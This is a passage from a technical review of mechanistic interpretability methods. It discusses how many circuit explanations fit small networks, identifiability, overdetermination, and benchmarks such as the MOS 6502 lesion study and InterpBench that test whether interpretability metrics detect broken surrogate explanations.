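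The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. That parasite is harmless because no researcher would propose such a mechanism. The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was reasonable. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from 7 + 4, and a published benchmark had suggested that a language model might also store a carry variable. Llama 3.1-8B answers more than 99 per cent of two-digit additions correctly. Copying the supposed carry from "18 and 11" into "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such interventions often worked with the new map, although rotations alone had failed.

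Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions found with the map. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. They acknowledge that self-repair might hide some of the damage, but the result suggests that the model can add without this "carry".

They also moved prompts to different points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For genuine number agreement, ordinary singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. Ordinary prompts with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. If a variable drives the output, ordinary prompts with different values of that variable should already lie in different output regions, and an investigator can check whether they do. The diagnosis still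 depends partly on judgment, because the researchers define the causal independence of the two directions only informally.

### Restricting the map

Defenders of causal abstraction usually reply that arbitrary maps should not be allowed. If an investigator has good reason to think that a network encodes a variable linearly, then a linear map is a fair test, and the 2025 theorem does not apply. Sutter and colleagues accept this and recommend deciding case by case. However, the restriction needs support from outside the test. They lean towards linear encoding in the Pythia model because the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's own performance, while the flexible map's accuracy was high throughout, but they say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests the map had itself learned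 part of the task.

Another defence is to require that a map generalise. The 2025 theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data and use it on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map for indirect objects on one set of names, and its accuracy was low when they tested it on another. That is a sensible reason to reject the map, although the maps had passed when tested on familiar names.

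Testing whether an alignment generalises to new inputs is less effective against parasites. Sutter and Yao's group evaluated them on held-out prompts. If one direction separates new inputs correctly and the other still steers the output, the combination should keep working. The altered state may also be one the model reaches naturally on other inputs, so checking that interventions stay within the natural range may not catch the parasite either. Restricting the map and testing it on new kinds of input both remove bad alignments, but the carry result indicates that an investigator should also delete the supposed variable and look at where natural states lie.

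### Counting the explanations of a small network

Suppose the map is as strict as anyone could want, and each surrogate variable must correspond to particular neurons. Many surrogates may still fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, then searched in four ways:

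- **Circuits.** They ran every subgraph of the network on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly.
- **Interpretations.** For each perfect circuit, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such that the gates' values always matched the neurons' activations.
- **Algorithms.** They took logical formulas that compute XOR and asked which ones the network could be said to implement.
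- **Mappings.** For each formula, they tried assigning its intermediate steps to different groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

The network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The researchers tried only two formulas on this network. Both fitted, with 159 perfect mappings between them. (They counted a mapping only if no other covered more activations.)

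As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. The true interpretation counts are higher, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save time.

Some of this variety is more apparent than real. In another network of the same size, one neuron in the first hidden layer counts as a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1) if the investigator reads activations above −0.003 as 1 and lower ones as 0, but as a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) if the threshold is 0.321. Both readings fit because the neuron's activation is high when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. A surrogate with a three-valued variable would describe the neuron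 better than either gate. The two readings conflict partly because the admissible class allows only zeros and ones.

Other conflicts are harder to dismiss. When two circuits use different neurons, someone deciding which neurons to edit would reach a different answer from each. More realistic training conditions had mixed effects on the number of explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced it, but only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

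Méloux and colleagues could not search a larger network exhaustively, so they trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last few layers. These contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit. This does not prove that a language model has as many explanations for each behaviour. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why, which seems fair given how steeply the counts rose.

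### Identifiability and estimation error

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if perfect data would determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the term to an interpretability task, which consists of the questions asked, the admissible surrogates and the discrepancy. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible surrogate has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the investigator has agreed to ignore. The infinitely many rescaled chains count as one surrogate only if the investigator ignores units.

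A lack of identifiability is easy to confuse with estimation error, which comes from limited data or from arbitrary choices such as a random seed. Suppose an investigator searches for a circuit five times, on five samples of prompts, and gets five different circuits. The samples may have been too small, which is estimation error, and the results will then converge with larger samples. Or all five circuits may fit perfectly, which is a lack of identifiability, and the search will then keep returning one or another of them however much data it has.

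EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a widely used method for finding circuits, could suffer from both problems. It estimates the importance of each connection from the slope of the output at several points between a corrupted run and a normal one, then keeps the connections with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard examined the variance of its results in another 2025 paper, which treats circuit discovery as statistical estimation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites such work as evidence that circuits change with minor experimental choices, and recommends repeating the search over different seeds, datasets and settings. Repeating the search shows how much the results vary but cannot reveal circuits that the search never returns, so even a perfectly stable method may be choosing one of many equally good circuits.

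### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several surrogates can fit the same evidence, underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that the class of surrogates is too flexible for the evidence to single one out. For example, infinitely many cubic curves pass through three given points, but only one straight line or parabola does. The paper associates this problem mainly with predictive methods such as probes. The remedy is to narrow the class, for instance by penalising complexity. This produces a single answer, but that answer may be wrong, because the true relation may have been cubic.

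Overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, is a property of the system. It mainly affects methods based on ablation and other interventions. The paper gives a minimal example. An input bit X is copied to A and to B, and the output is

Y = A OR B.

The output always equals X. The candidates are the circuits that contain A, B, both or neither, with everything left out set to 0. The table gives their outputs on ordinary inputs and, for X = 0, their outputs when an experimenter sets A or B to 1.

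| Model | Ordinary inputs | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the system perfectly on ordinary inputs. A circuit ignores interventions on parts it leaves out, so the circuit with only A gives 0 when B is set to 1. When the investigator tests both interventions, only the circuit with A and B still matches. Testing more interventions solves the problem here, but preferring small circuits would have ruled out the only complete answer.

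Adding questions can never make this kind of ambiguity worse. A surrogate is an exact fit if it answers every question correctly, so new questions can rule out surrogates that fit before but cannot admit any that failed to fit. For the same reason, an investigator cannot make an explanation unique by dropping questions.

The argument applies only to exact fits. In the section on purposes, surrogate A had an expected error of 2p and surrogate B an error of 1, where p is the share of questions about interventions. A is the better surrogate when p is 0, but adding intervention questions until p is one half makes the two tie. This can happen because neither surrogate then fits exactly. Most surrogates for trained networks are also approximate, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

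In the OR example, the investigator also knew which interventions would separate the pathways. In a large network, a backup pathway may work only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance where to look. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem.

### Reporting every fit or choosing the simplest

If the ambiguity remains, the investigator can report all the surrogates that fit. For the OR system tested only on ordinary inputs, this means reporting that A and B are each sufficient rather than calling A "the circuit". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this practice and, for noisy data, proposes reporting a confidence set instead of the set of exact fits. The paper also describes a Bayesian version, in which the investigator assigns a probability to each candidate and updates the probabilities as results come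 in. If the probability is still spread over several circuits after many tests, that is a sign that the tests cannot distinguish them.

A summary of what the 45,543 interpretations have in common might be helpful, though a list of them would not be. If every circuit that fits contains a certain neuron, an engineer can treat that neuron as important without knowing which circuit is right. If the circuits share nothing, the evidence doesn't justify presenting one of them as the mechanism.

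Scientists often choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can single out one explanation, and ask whether anyone should dismiss a completely different mechanism because it needs one more node. In the OR system, simplicity gives no reason to prefer A or B. Swapping the two leaves the system unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike must rank them equally.

Simplicity does more good in the second XOR network. The researchers tested 56 formulas there and found perfect mappings for four. Two of the four contain a redundant step: they compute XOR and then combine it with A OR B (or its negation), which cannot change the answer. The other two are

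(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

and

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)).

These have the same two intermediate steps, assigned to the same neurons, with 0 and 1 swapped. Removing the redundant steps and ignoring the swap leaves a single algorithm. Its location remains uncertain because either of two neurons can supply A OR B. In this network, simplicity therefore reduced twelve mappings to two that differ in only one neuron, but it did not produce a unique explanation.

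Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends partly on one's view of explanation. A pragmatist can accept several surrogates if each gives the right predictions or the right control over the network. Méloux and colleagues compare such surrogates to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. A realist needs identifiability before claiming to have found the network's algorithm. A high score for one candidate is not enough, because an incompatible one may score equally well.

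Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter causal criteria could help, particularly a requirement to justify whatever the explanation leaves out. In 2026, some of the same researchers proposed one such criterion, the unmapped-variable test. The circuit with only A would fail this test, because disturbing B changes the output when X is 0.

### When two interpretations count as the same

Some of the apparent conflicts disappeared once the investigator ignored units or swaps of 0 and 1. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a general rule for which differences to ignore. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. If maps may change units, every system that implements m = 2x, z = m + 3 also implements the version with m = 3x, so the two count as one interpretation.

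Nobody can list every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by comparing models. Their method doesn't require a description of either model's algorithm. It takes three steps:

1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same.
2. Compare the variants' internal representations, according to how well a linear function can turn one into the other.
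3. Check whether a variant is closer to another variant of its own model than to a variant of the other model.

If the two models share an interpretation, the own-model variant should be closer only about half the time. Each round makes two such comparisons, one starting from each model, and the score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which the own-model variant was at least as close. Over 10 rounds, s = 10 gives a score of 1, s = 16 gives 0.4, and s = 20 gives 0.

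Sun and Toneva first tested the method on cases where they knew the answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count the numbers. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected broad similarities between methods.

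They then turned to language models performing indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models of two sizes and a different one across Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If results like these hold up, a researcher could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one.

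The method compares two models, whereas the uniqueness problem concerns rival interpretations of one model. A high score would show that another network probably shares the right interpretation of an XOR network, but not which of the 45,543 interpretations is right. The principle behind the method applies more directly to this problem, but it depends on which maps are permitted. If any one-to-one recoding is acceptable, the 2025 theorem implies that every network meeting its conditions implements every algorithm for its task, so all those algorithms, including lookup tables, would be equivalent. Sun and Toneva acknowledge a related difficulty, and tie each interpretation to a chosen level of detail because a definition without one leads to pathological results.

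The first step of the method also relies on knowing which components lie outside the circuit. In the language-model experiment, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from earlier studies. If a model has several valid circuits, a component outside one may be essential to another, and changing it could alter the mechanism that the variants are supposed to share.

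## Tests on systems whose correct explanation is known

When two criteria disagree about a surrogate for a trained network, nobody understands the network well enough to tell which one is wrong. Researchers therefore also test criteria on systems that people designed or already understand. A criterion that rejects the accepted explanation of such a system, or accepts a broken version of that explanation, is a poor guide to systems that nobody understands.

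### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014) retells the joke in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, remove a transistor from each and look for a statistically significant buzz.

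In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They used a simulation that tracks 3,510 transistors and is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the three games as behaviours and transistor switching as neuron firing, then applied standard methods from neuroscience.

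In one test, Jonas and Kording damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of a further 186 stopped only one. Knowing that a part was necessary for a behaviour did not reveal what the part does. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, so an analyst would be wrong to conclude that some of the last group are "Donkey Kong transistors".

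Methods that look for information did no better. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, even though none of the paper's five examples is directly related to that brightness. Jonas and Kording also compressed the whole chip's activity into six patterns, some of which followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them explained little about how the chip processes information.

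Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's future activity, gave mixed results. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. When the chip ran the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

The study is a strong warning about applying these methods to complicated behaviour, but it is weaker evidence against interventions in general. The recordings covered only the start of each game, and Jonas and Kording say they would have learned far more from lesions if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was running. They also had no numerical score for success and instead compared the results with what a student of electrical engineering knows about processors. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural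 Circuit* (2021) cites their study as evidence that the field needs formal definitions.

Jonas and Kording were trying to discover an explanation. They thought testing one would be reasonably easy if someone could propose the right structure.

### Ten systems with correct and broken surrogates

Méloux and colleagues examined that second task in their July 2026 benchmark. They chose ten systems with widely accepted explanations and wrote an abstraction map for each. They broke the match between system and surrogate in 28 ways and checked which of more than thirty metrics could distinguish the broken versions from the correct ones.

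| System | Surrogate | One of the broken versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gas of 128 particles | Ideal gas law | The gas is too dense |
| Individual predators and prey | Lotka–Volterra equations | The animals die of old age |
| Particles diffusing along a line | Heat equation | The diffusion rate is zero |
| Vibrating lattice | Heat equation in two dimensions | The diffusion rate is ten times too high |
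| Simulated magnet | Ising model, a rigid grid of spins | The spins interact twice as strongly |
| Transformer compiled with Tracr | Program that ranks tokens | The ranking is reversed |
| Gene network in a fly embryo | Rule with two variables | The map points to the wrong cells |
| Wires of a two-bit adder | Arithmetic on whole numbers | OR replaces XOR |
| Transistor voltages in a half-adder | Logic gates | OR replaces XOR |
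| MOS 6502 processor | Simulation of its gates or its instructions | One bit of the accumulator is stuck at 0 |

The surrogate for the gas is the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from volume and temperature. It had a Causal Abstraction Error of 0.023 at low density, where the particles rarely interact. The error rose steadily as Méloux and colleagues increased the density, and was close to 1 at nine times the original density. They also replaced the temperature T in the law with a power of T. The error was near zero for the correct power, 1, but about 0.7 for a power of 0.5 and 0.42 for 1.5. The score therefore measures how wrong a law is, at least when the mistakes are this large.

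Small differences in error are less reliable. The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law for the size and attraction of the particles, and Méloux and colleagues describe it as slightly more faithful in most conditions at low density. Their figures support this only for pressure, which it predicted with an error of 0.014. The ideal gas law predicted volume (0.040 against 0.052) and temperature (0.028 against 0.044) more accurately. With ten samples per evaluation, any of these differences could be due to chance.

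The adder is useful because its surrogate has an internal step. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the circuit first adds the right-hand digits, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. It then adds the left-hand digits and the carry, which gives 0 and another carry, so the answer is 100, or 4. The system simulates every wire, while the surrogate has variables for the two numbers, the carries and the sum. One broken version of the surrogate has the opposite value for the internal carry and compensates in the next step, so its answers are always right, like those of the surrogate with m = 3x.

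The processor test is much easier than the problem Jonas and Kording tackled. The simulations of transistors, gates and instructions all output the same registers, so the map matches each register to itself. The metrics only have to detect a fault such as the accumulator's highest bit being stuck at 0, which turns 200 into 72 and leaves every number below 128 unchanged. Passing this test does not show that a metric could help someone discover registers in an unfamiliar chip.

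### Results by family

Méloux and colleagues converted each metric to an error between 0 and 1. They required an error of at most 0.10 for a correct surrogate and at least 0.15 for a broken one.

Many metrics failed because they did not apply to enough systems. Measures that compare trajectories, such as dynamic time warping, work only on systems that change over time. Among the widely applicable metrics, information-bottleneck scores and several measures of response to inputs, including Sobol indices, gave high errors even to correct surrogates. Some other metrics were usually right when they flagged a surrogate as broken but missed many broken ones. The causal abstraction metrics applied most widely and had the highest AUROC, which here is the probability that a broken surrogate gets a higher error than a correct one.

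Some of these verdicts depend on the thresholds. Méloux and colleagues convert R² to an error with the formula (1 − R²)/2, so a broken surrogate that still explains 80 per cent of the variation gets 0.10 and passes as correct. With the equally natural formula 1 − R², it would get 0.20 and fail. They also chose the thresholds after seeing the scores. The AUROC results are more convincing because they depend only on how each metric ranks the surrogates.

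Even so, most of the ten systems do not test what distinguishes causal metrics from the other metrics. Apart from the adder's internal carry, nearly all the surrogates' variables are inputs or outputs. Setting the temperature of the gas, for example, means choosing an input, which is also part of comparing outputs. The causal metrics' advantage on these systems therefore probably comes partly from how Méloux and colleagues sampled and scaled the scores.

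Méloux and colleagues say that they computed Sobol indices from too few samples on several systems, and that the poor results do not show the indices to be uninformative. Three other metrics in the comparison use a version of the Causal Abstraction Error in their calculations, so they are not independent of it.

### Six controlled experiments

The stronger evidence comes from six small experiments, each with a correct and a broken surrogate. Méloux and colleagues ran each metric 100 times on both surrogates and used a Mann–Whitney test to see whether the two sets of scores differed. Three of the experiments appeared in earlier sections: the chain with the wrong intermediate variable, the hidden XOR path and the unreachable states.

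The hidden-confounder experiment uses predators and prey. According to the surrogate, the initial populations determine the final ones. The system also contains a resource r, which the surrogate leaves out, and multiplies the final number of prey by

1 + γr.

In the correct case γ is 0, so the resource has no effect. In the broken case γ is not 0, but r stays at 0 unless an experimenter disturbs it. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the equations predict 100 prey. The system also gives 100 in an ordinary run, but setting r to 1 raises this to 150. Without the unmapped-variable test, the Causal Abstraction Error was near 0 for the broken surrogate. With the test it was near 1. ("Confounder" normally means a common cause of two variables, whereas this resource acts only on the prey.)

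In the spurious-mediator experiment, x affects m and y separately:

m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2.

The broken surrogate makes y depend on m instead, with y = 1.5m + 0.5. Both models give m = 5 and y = 8 when x is 2. If the experimenter sets m to 9, y stays at 8 in the system but rises to 14 in the surrogate. Someone who trusted the surrogate would try to control y by changing m, which has no effect on it.

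The wrong-direction experiment swaps the two models. The system now computes y = 1.5m + 0.5, and the surrogate computes y = 3x + 2 directly from x. Setting m to 9 when x is 2 changes y to 14 in the system but leaves it at 8 in the surrogate. The experiment's name is a little misleading, because the surrogate omits the effect of m on y rather than reversing its direction.

| Broken surrogate | Interchange-intervention accuracy | Causal Abstraction Error without the unmapped-variable test | Causal Abstraction Error with the test |
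|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Hidden XOR path | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong intermediate variable | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Spurious mediator | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Unreachable states | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Wrong causal direction | Missed | Detected | Detected |

No measure based on outputs, responses or information succeeded consistently. Only the Causal Abstraction Error with the unmapped-variable test detected all six faults, whether the experimenters sampled interventions top-down or bottom-up.

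Two of the results for interchange interventions are puzzling. In the wrong-direction experiment, copying m from a run with x = 4 into a run with x = 2 sets m to 9, so the outputs should differ, as above. In the unreachable-states experiment, copying ordinary values should reveal no fault. By this reasoning, the score would detect the spurious mediator and the wrong direction, which is the same number of faults as reported but not the same two. Méloux and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which may come from how they implemented the score.

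For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough for the causal abstraction metrics to distinguish broken surrogates from correct ones nearly every time. The gas needed more because its measurements vary more from run to run. Thirty might not be enough for a real network, because an investigator would have no correct surrogate for comparison and would have to judge a single score against a threshold.

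### How far the results generalise

Output measures failed in the six experiments partly by design, because Méloux and colleagues built the broken surrogates to match the system in ordinary runs or to fail only under particular interventions. The experiments show that such faults are possible and that other tests can find them, but not how common the faults are among the explanations researchers propose. If most bad explanations also predict outputs badly, a quick output test would catch most of them.

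Méloux and colleagues also proposed the winning metric, and they chose the systems, the maps and the faults. Two of the six faults involve variables that the surrogate leaves out, which is the case their unmapped-variable test was designed for. A metric's success on faults its designers chose is weaker evidence than success on faults someone else chose. Anyone can still check the arithmetic of the small examples, and the code is public. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding systems from other researchers and possibly running blind evaluations.

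The ten main systems provide little further support for the unmapped-variable test. Méloux and colleagues say that only the adder and the gene network have unmapped variables, but in their detailed description of the adder they say it has none. The test has nothing to disturb in the other systems, so scores with and without it differ only by sampling noise. The test also made the fault in the unreachable-states experiment harder to detect.

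It is also hard to decide what counts as broken. All the surrogates in the benchmark are deterministic, and eight of the 28 broken versions only add random noise to the system. In another broken version, the predators and prey reproduce at random but at the same average rate as before. The Lotka–Volterra equations might still explain the average population well, so accepting them is not clearly a mistake. Someone who needs to know how much the population varies would have better reason to reject them.

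### Transformers with planted algorithms

A neural network with a known algorithm more closely resembles the networks researchers want to explain. Tracr can supply such networks, but they look unlike trained models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero and that no two features share neurons. A method could do well on these transformers by exploiting their simplicity.

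Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs. Ordinary interchange intervention training, described earlier, swaps only the parts that belong to the intended circuit, so it does not prevent other parts from affecting the output. For example, suppose the target is 3x + 2 and the network has three units:

h = 3x + 2, g1 = x, g2 = x, output = h + g1 − g2.

Only h belongs to the circuit. The output is right for every input, and swapping h between runs has exactly the intended effect. But when x is 1, replacing g1 with its value from a run with x = 4 raises the output from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues' strict version of the training also swaps the parts outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. In their tests, parts outside the circuit had much smaller effects after strict training than after ordinary training.

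InterpBench contains 86 of these transformers, including one for indirect object identification. Their weights resemble those of normally trained models much more closely than Tracr's do. On 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues ablated the parts of each model that a circuit-finding method had rejected. The strictly trained models' resulting accuracy correlated more closely with that of normal transformers than the compiled models' accuracy did.

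The planted circuit is still an imperfect standard for scoring methods. Strict training swaps only values that occur on the task, so it would not remove the hidden XOR path, whose two bits are always 0 there. A part outside the circuit can also add a constant that the output depends on, in which case zero ablation would make the correct circuit look incomplete. If several circuits fit a network equally well, a method may score lower for finding a valid circuit other than the planted one.

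Researchers have mainly used these models to compare methods for finding circuits. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 models. ACDC, which searches for connections it can remove without changing the model's behaviour, clearly outperformed a method that learns which nodes to keep. Basic edge attribution patching did badly, but the version that uses integrated gradients was competitive with ACDC.

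*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) breaks down the errors of three methods on 16 InterpBench cases. Most errors were missing connections, which made up 81 per cent of the total for the paper's own method, 75 per cent for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and 72 per cent for basic edge attribution patching. The paper describes false connections as the more serious problem in practice, but omissions matter a great deal for judging validity. The unmapped-variable test checks for this kind of error, so these results suggest that the test addresses a common fault and not only an artificial one.

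In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network on 25 cases with known circuits and used it to find the circuits in 16 others. The network's median AUROC for telling real connections from false ones was 0.946. A separate method, which they fitted to each case without using the known circuit, reached 0.950. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to artificial models of this kind. They know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Suitable artificial models are also hard to produce. Only 8 of 30 new candidates passed the team's checks.

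High scores on planted circuits may not carry over to ordinary networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this concern and notes that MIB, a 2025 benchmark, uses both synthetic and pretrained models. For pretrained models, researchers usually have to fall back on criteria such as circuit faithfulness, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. A benchmark that relies on one of these disputed criteria cannot show which criterion is right.

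### Designing a more decisive test

A better test would have different people design the metrics and the faults. One group could build systems and surrogates, some correct and some broken, and keep the answers secret. Other groups would submit metrics with thresholds fixed in advance, and each metric would be allowed the same number of runs. Each metric's supporters could tune it on practice systems, so that a poor result would not be due to careless implementation.

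The surrogates should have several internal variables and leave out large parts of the system, as explanations of neural networks do. Many of the faults should come from real mistakes, such as the connections that circuit-finding methods miss on InterpBench. A benchmark made this way would show how often each criterion fails in practice. It should also include approximate but correct surrogates, since a criterion that rejects every simplification would detect all the faults and still be useless.

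Some test cases should pair a wrong surrogate with a contrived map that makes it fit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their score evaluates whatever map it is given and does not rule out contrived ones, a weakness that tests using only sensible maps cannot measure.

Pretrained language models are the hardest to include because nobody knows their full mechanisms. Researchers can still plant a known mechanism in one, as Liu and Chen did with their hidden pathways, and check whether a metric detects when a surrogate leaves it out. The correct explanation is then known for that part of the model, though the rest remains unexplained.
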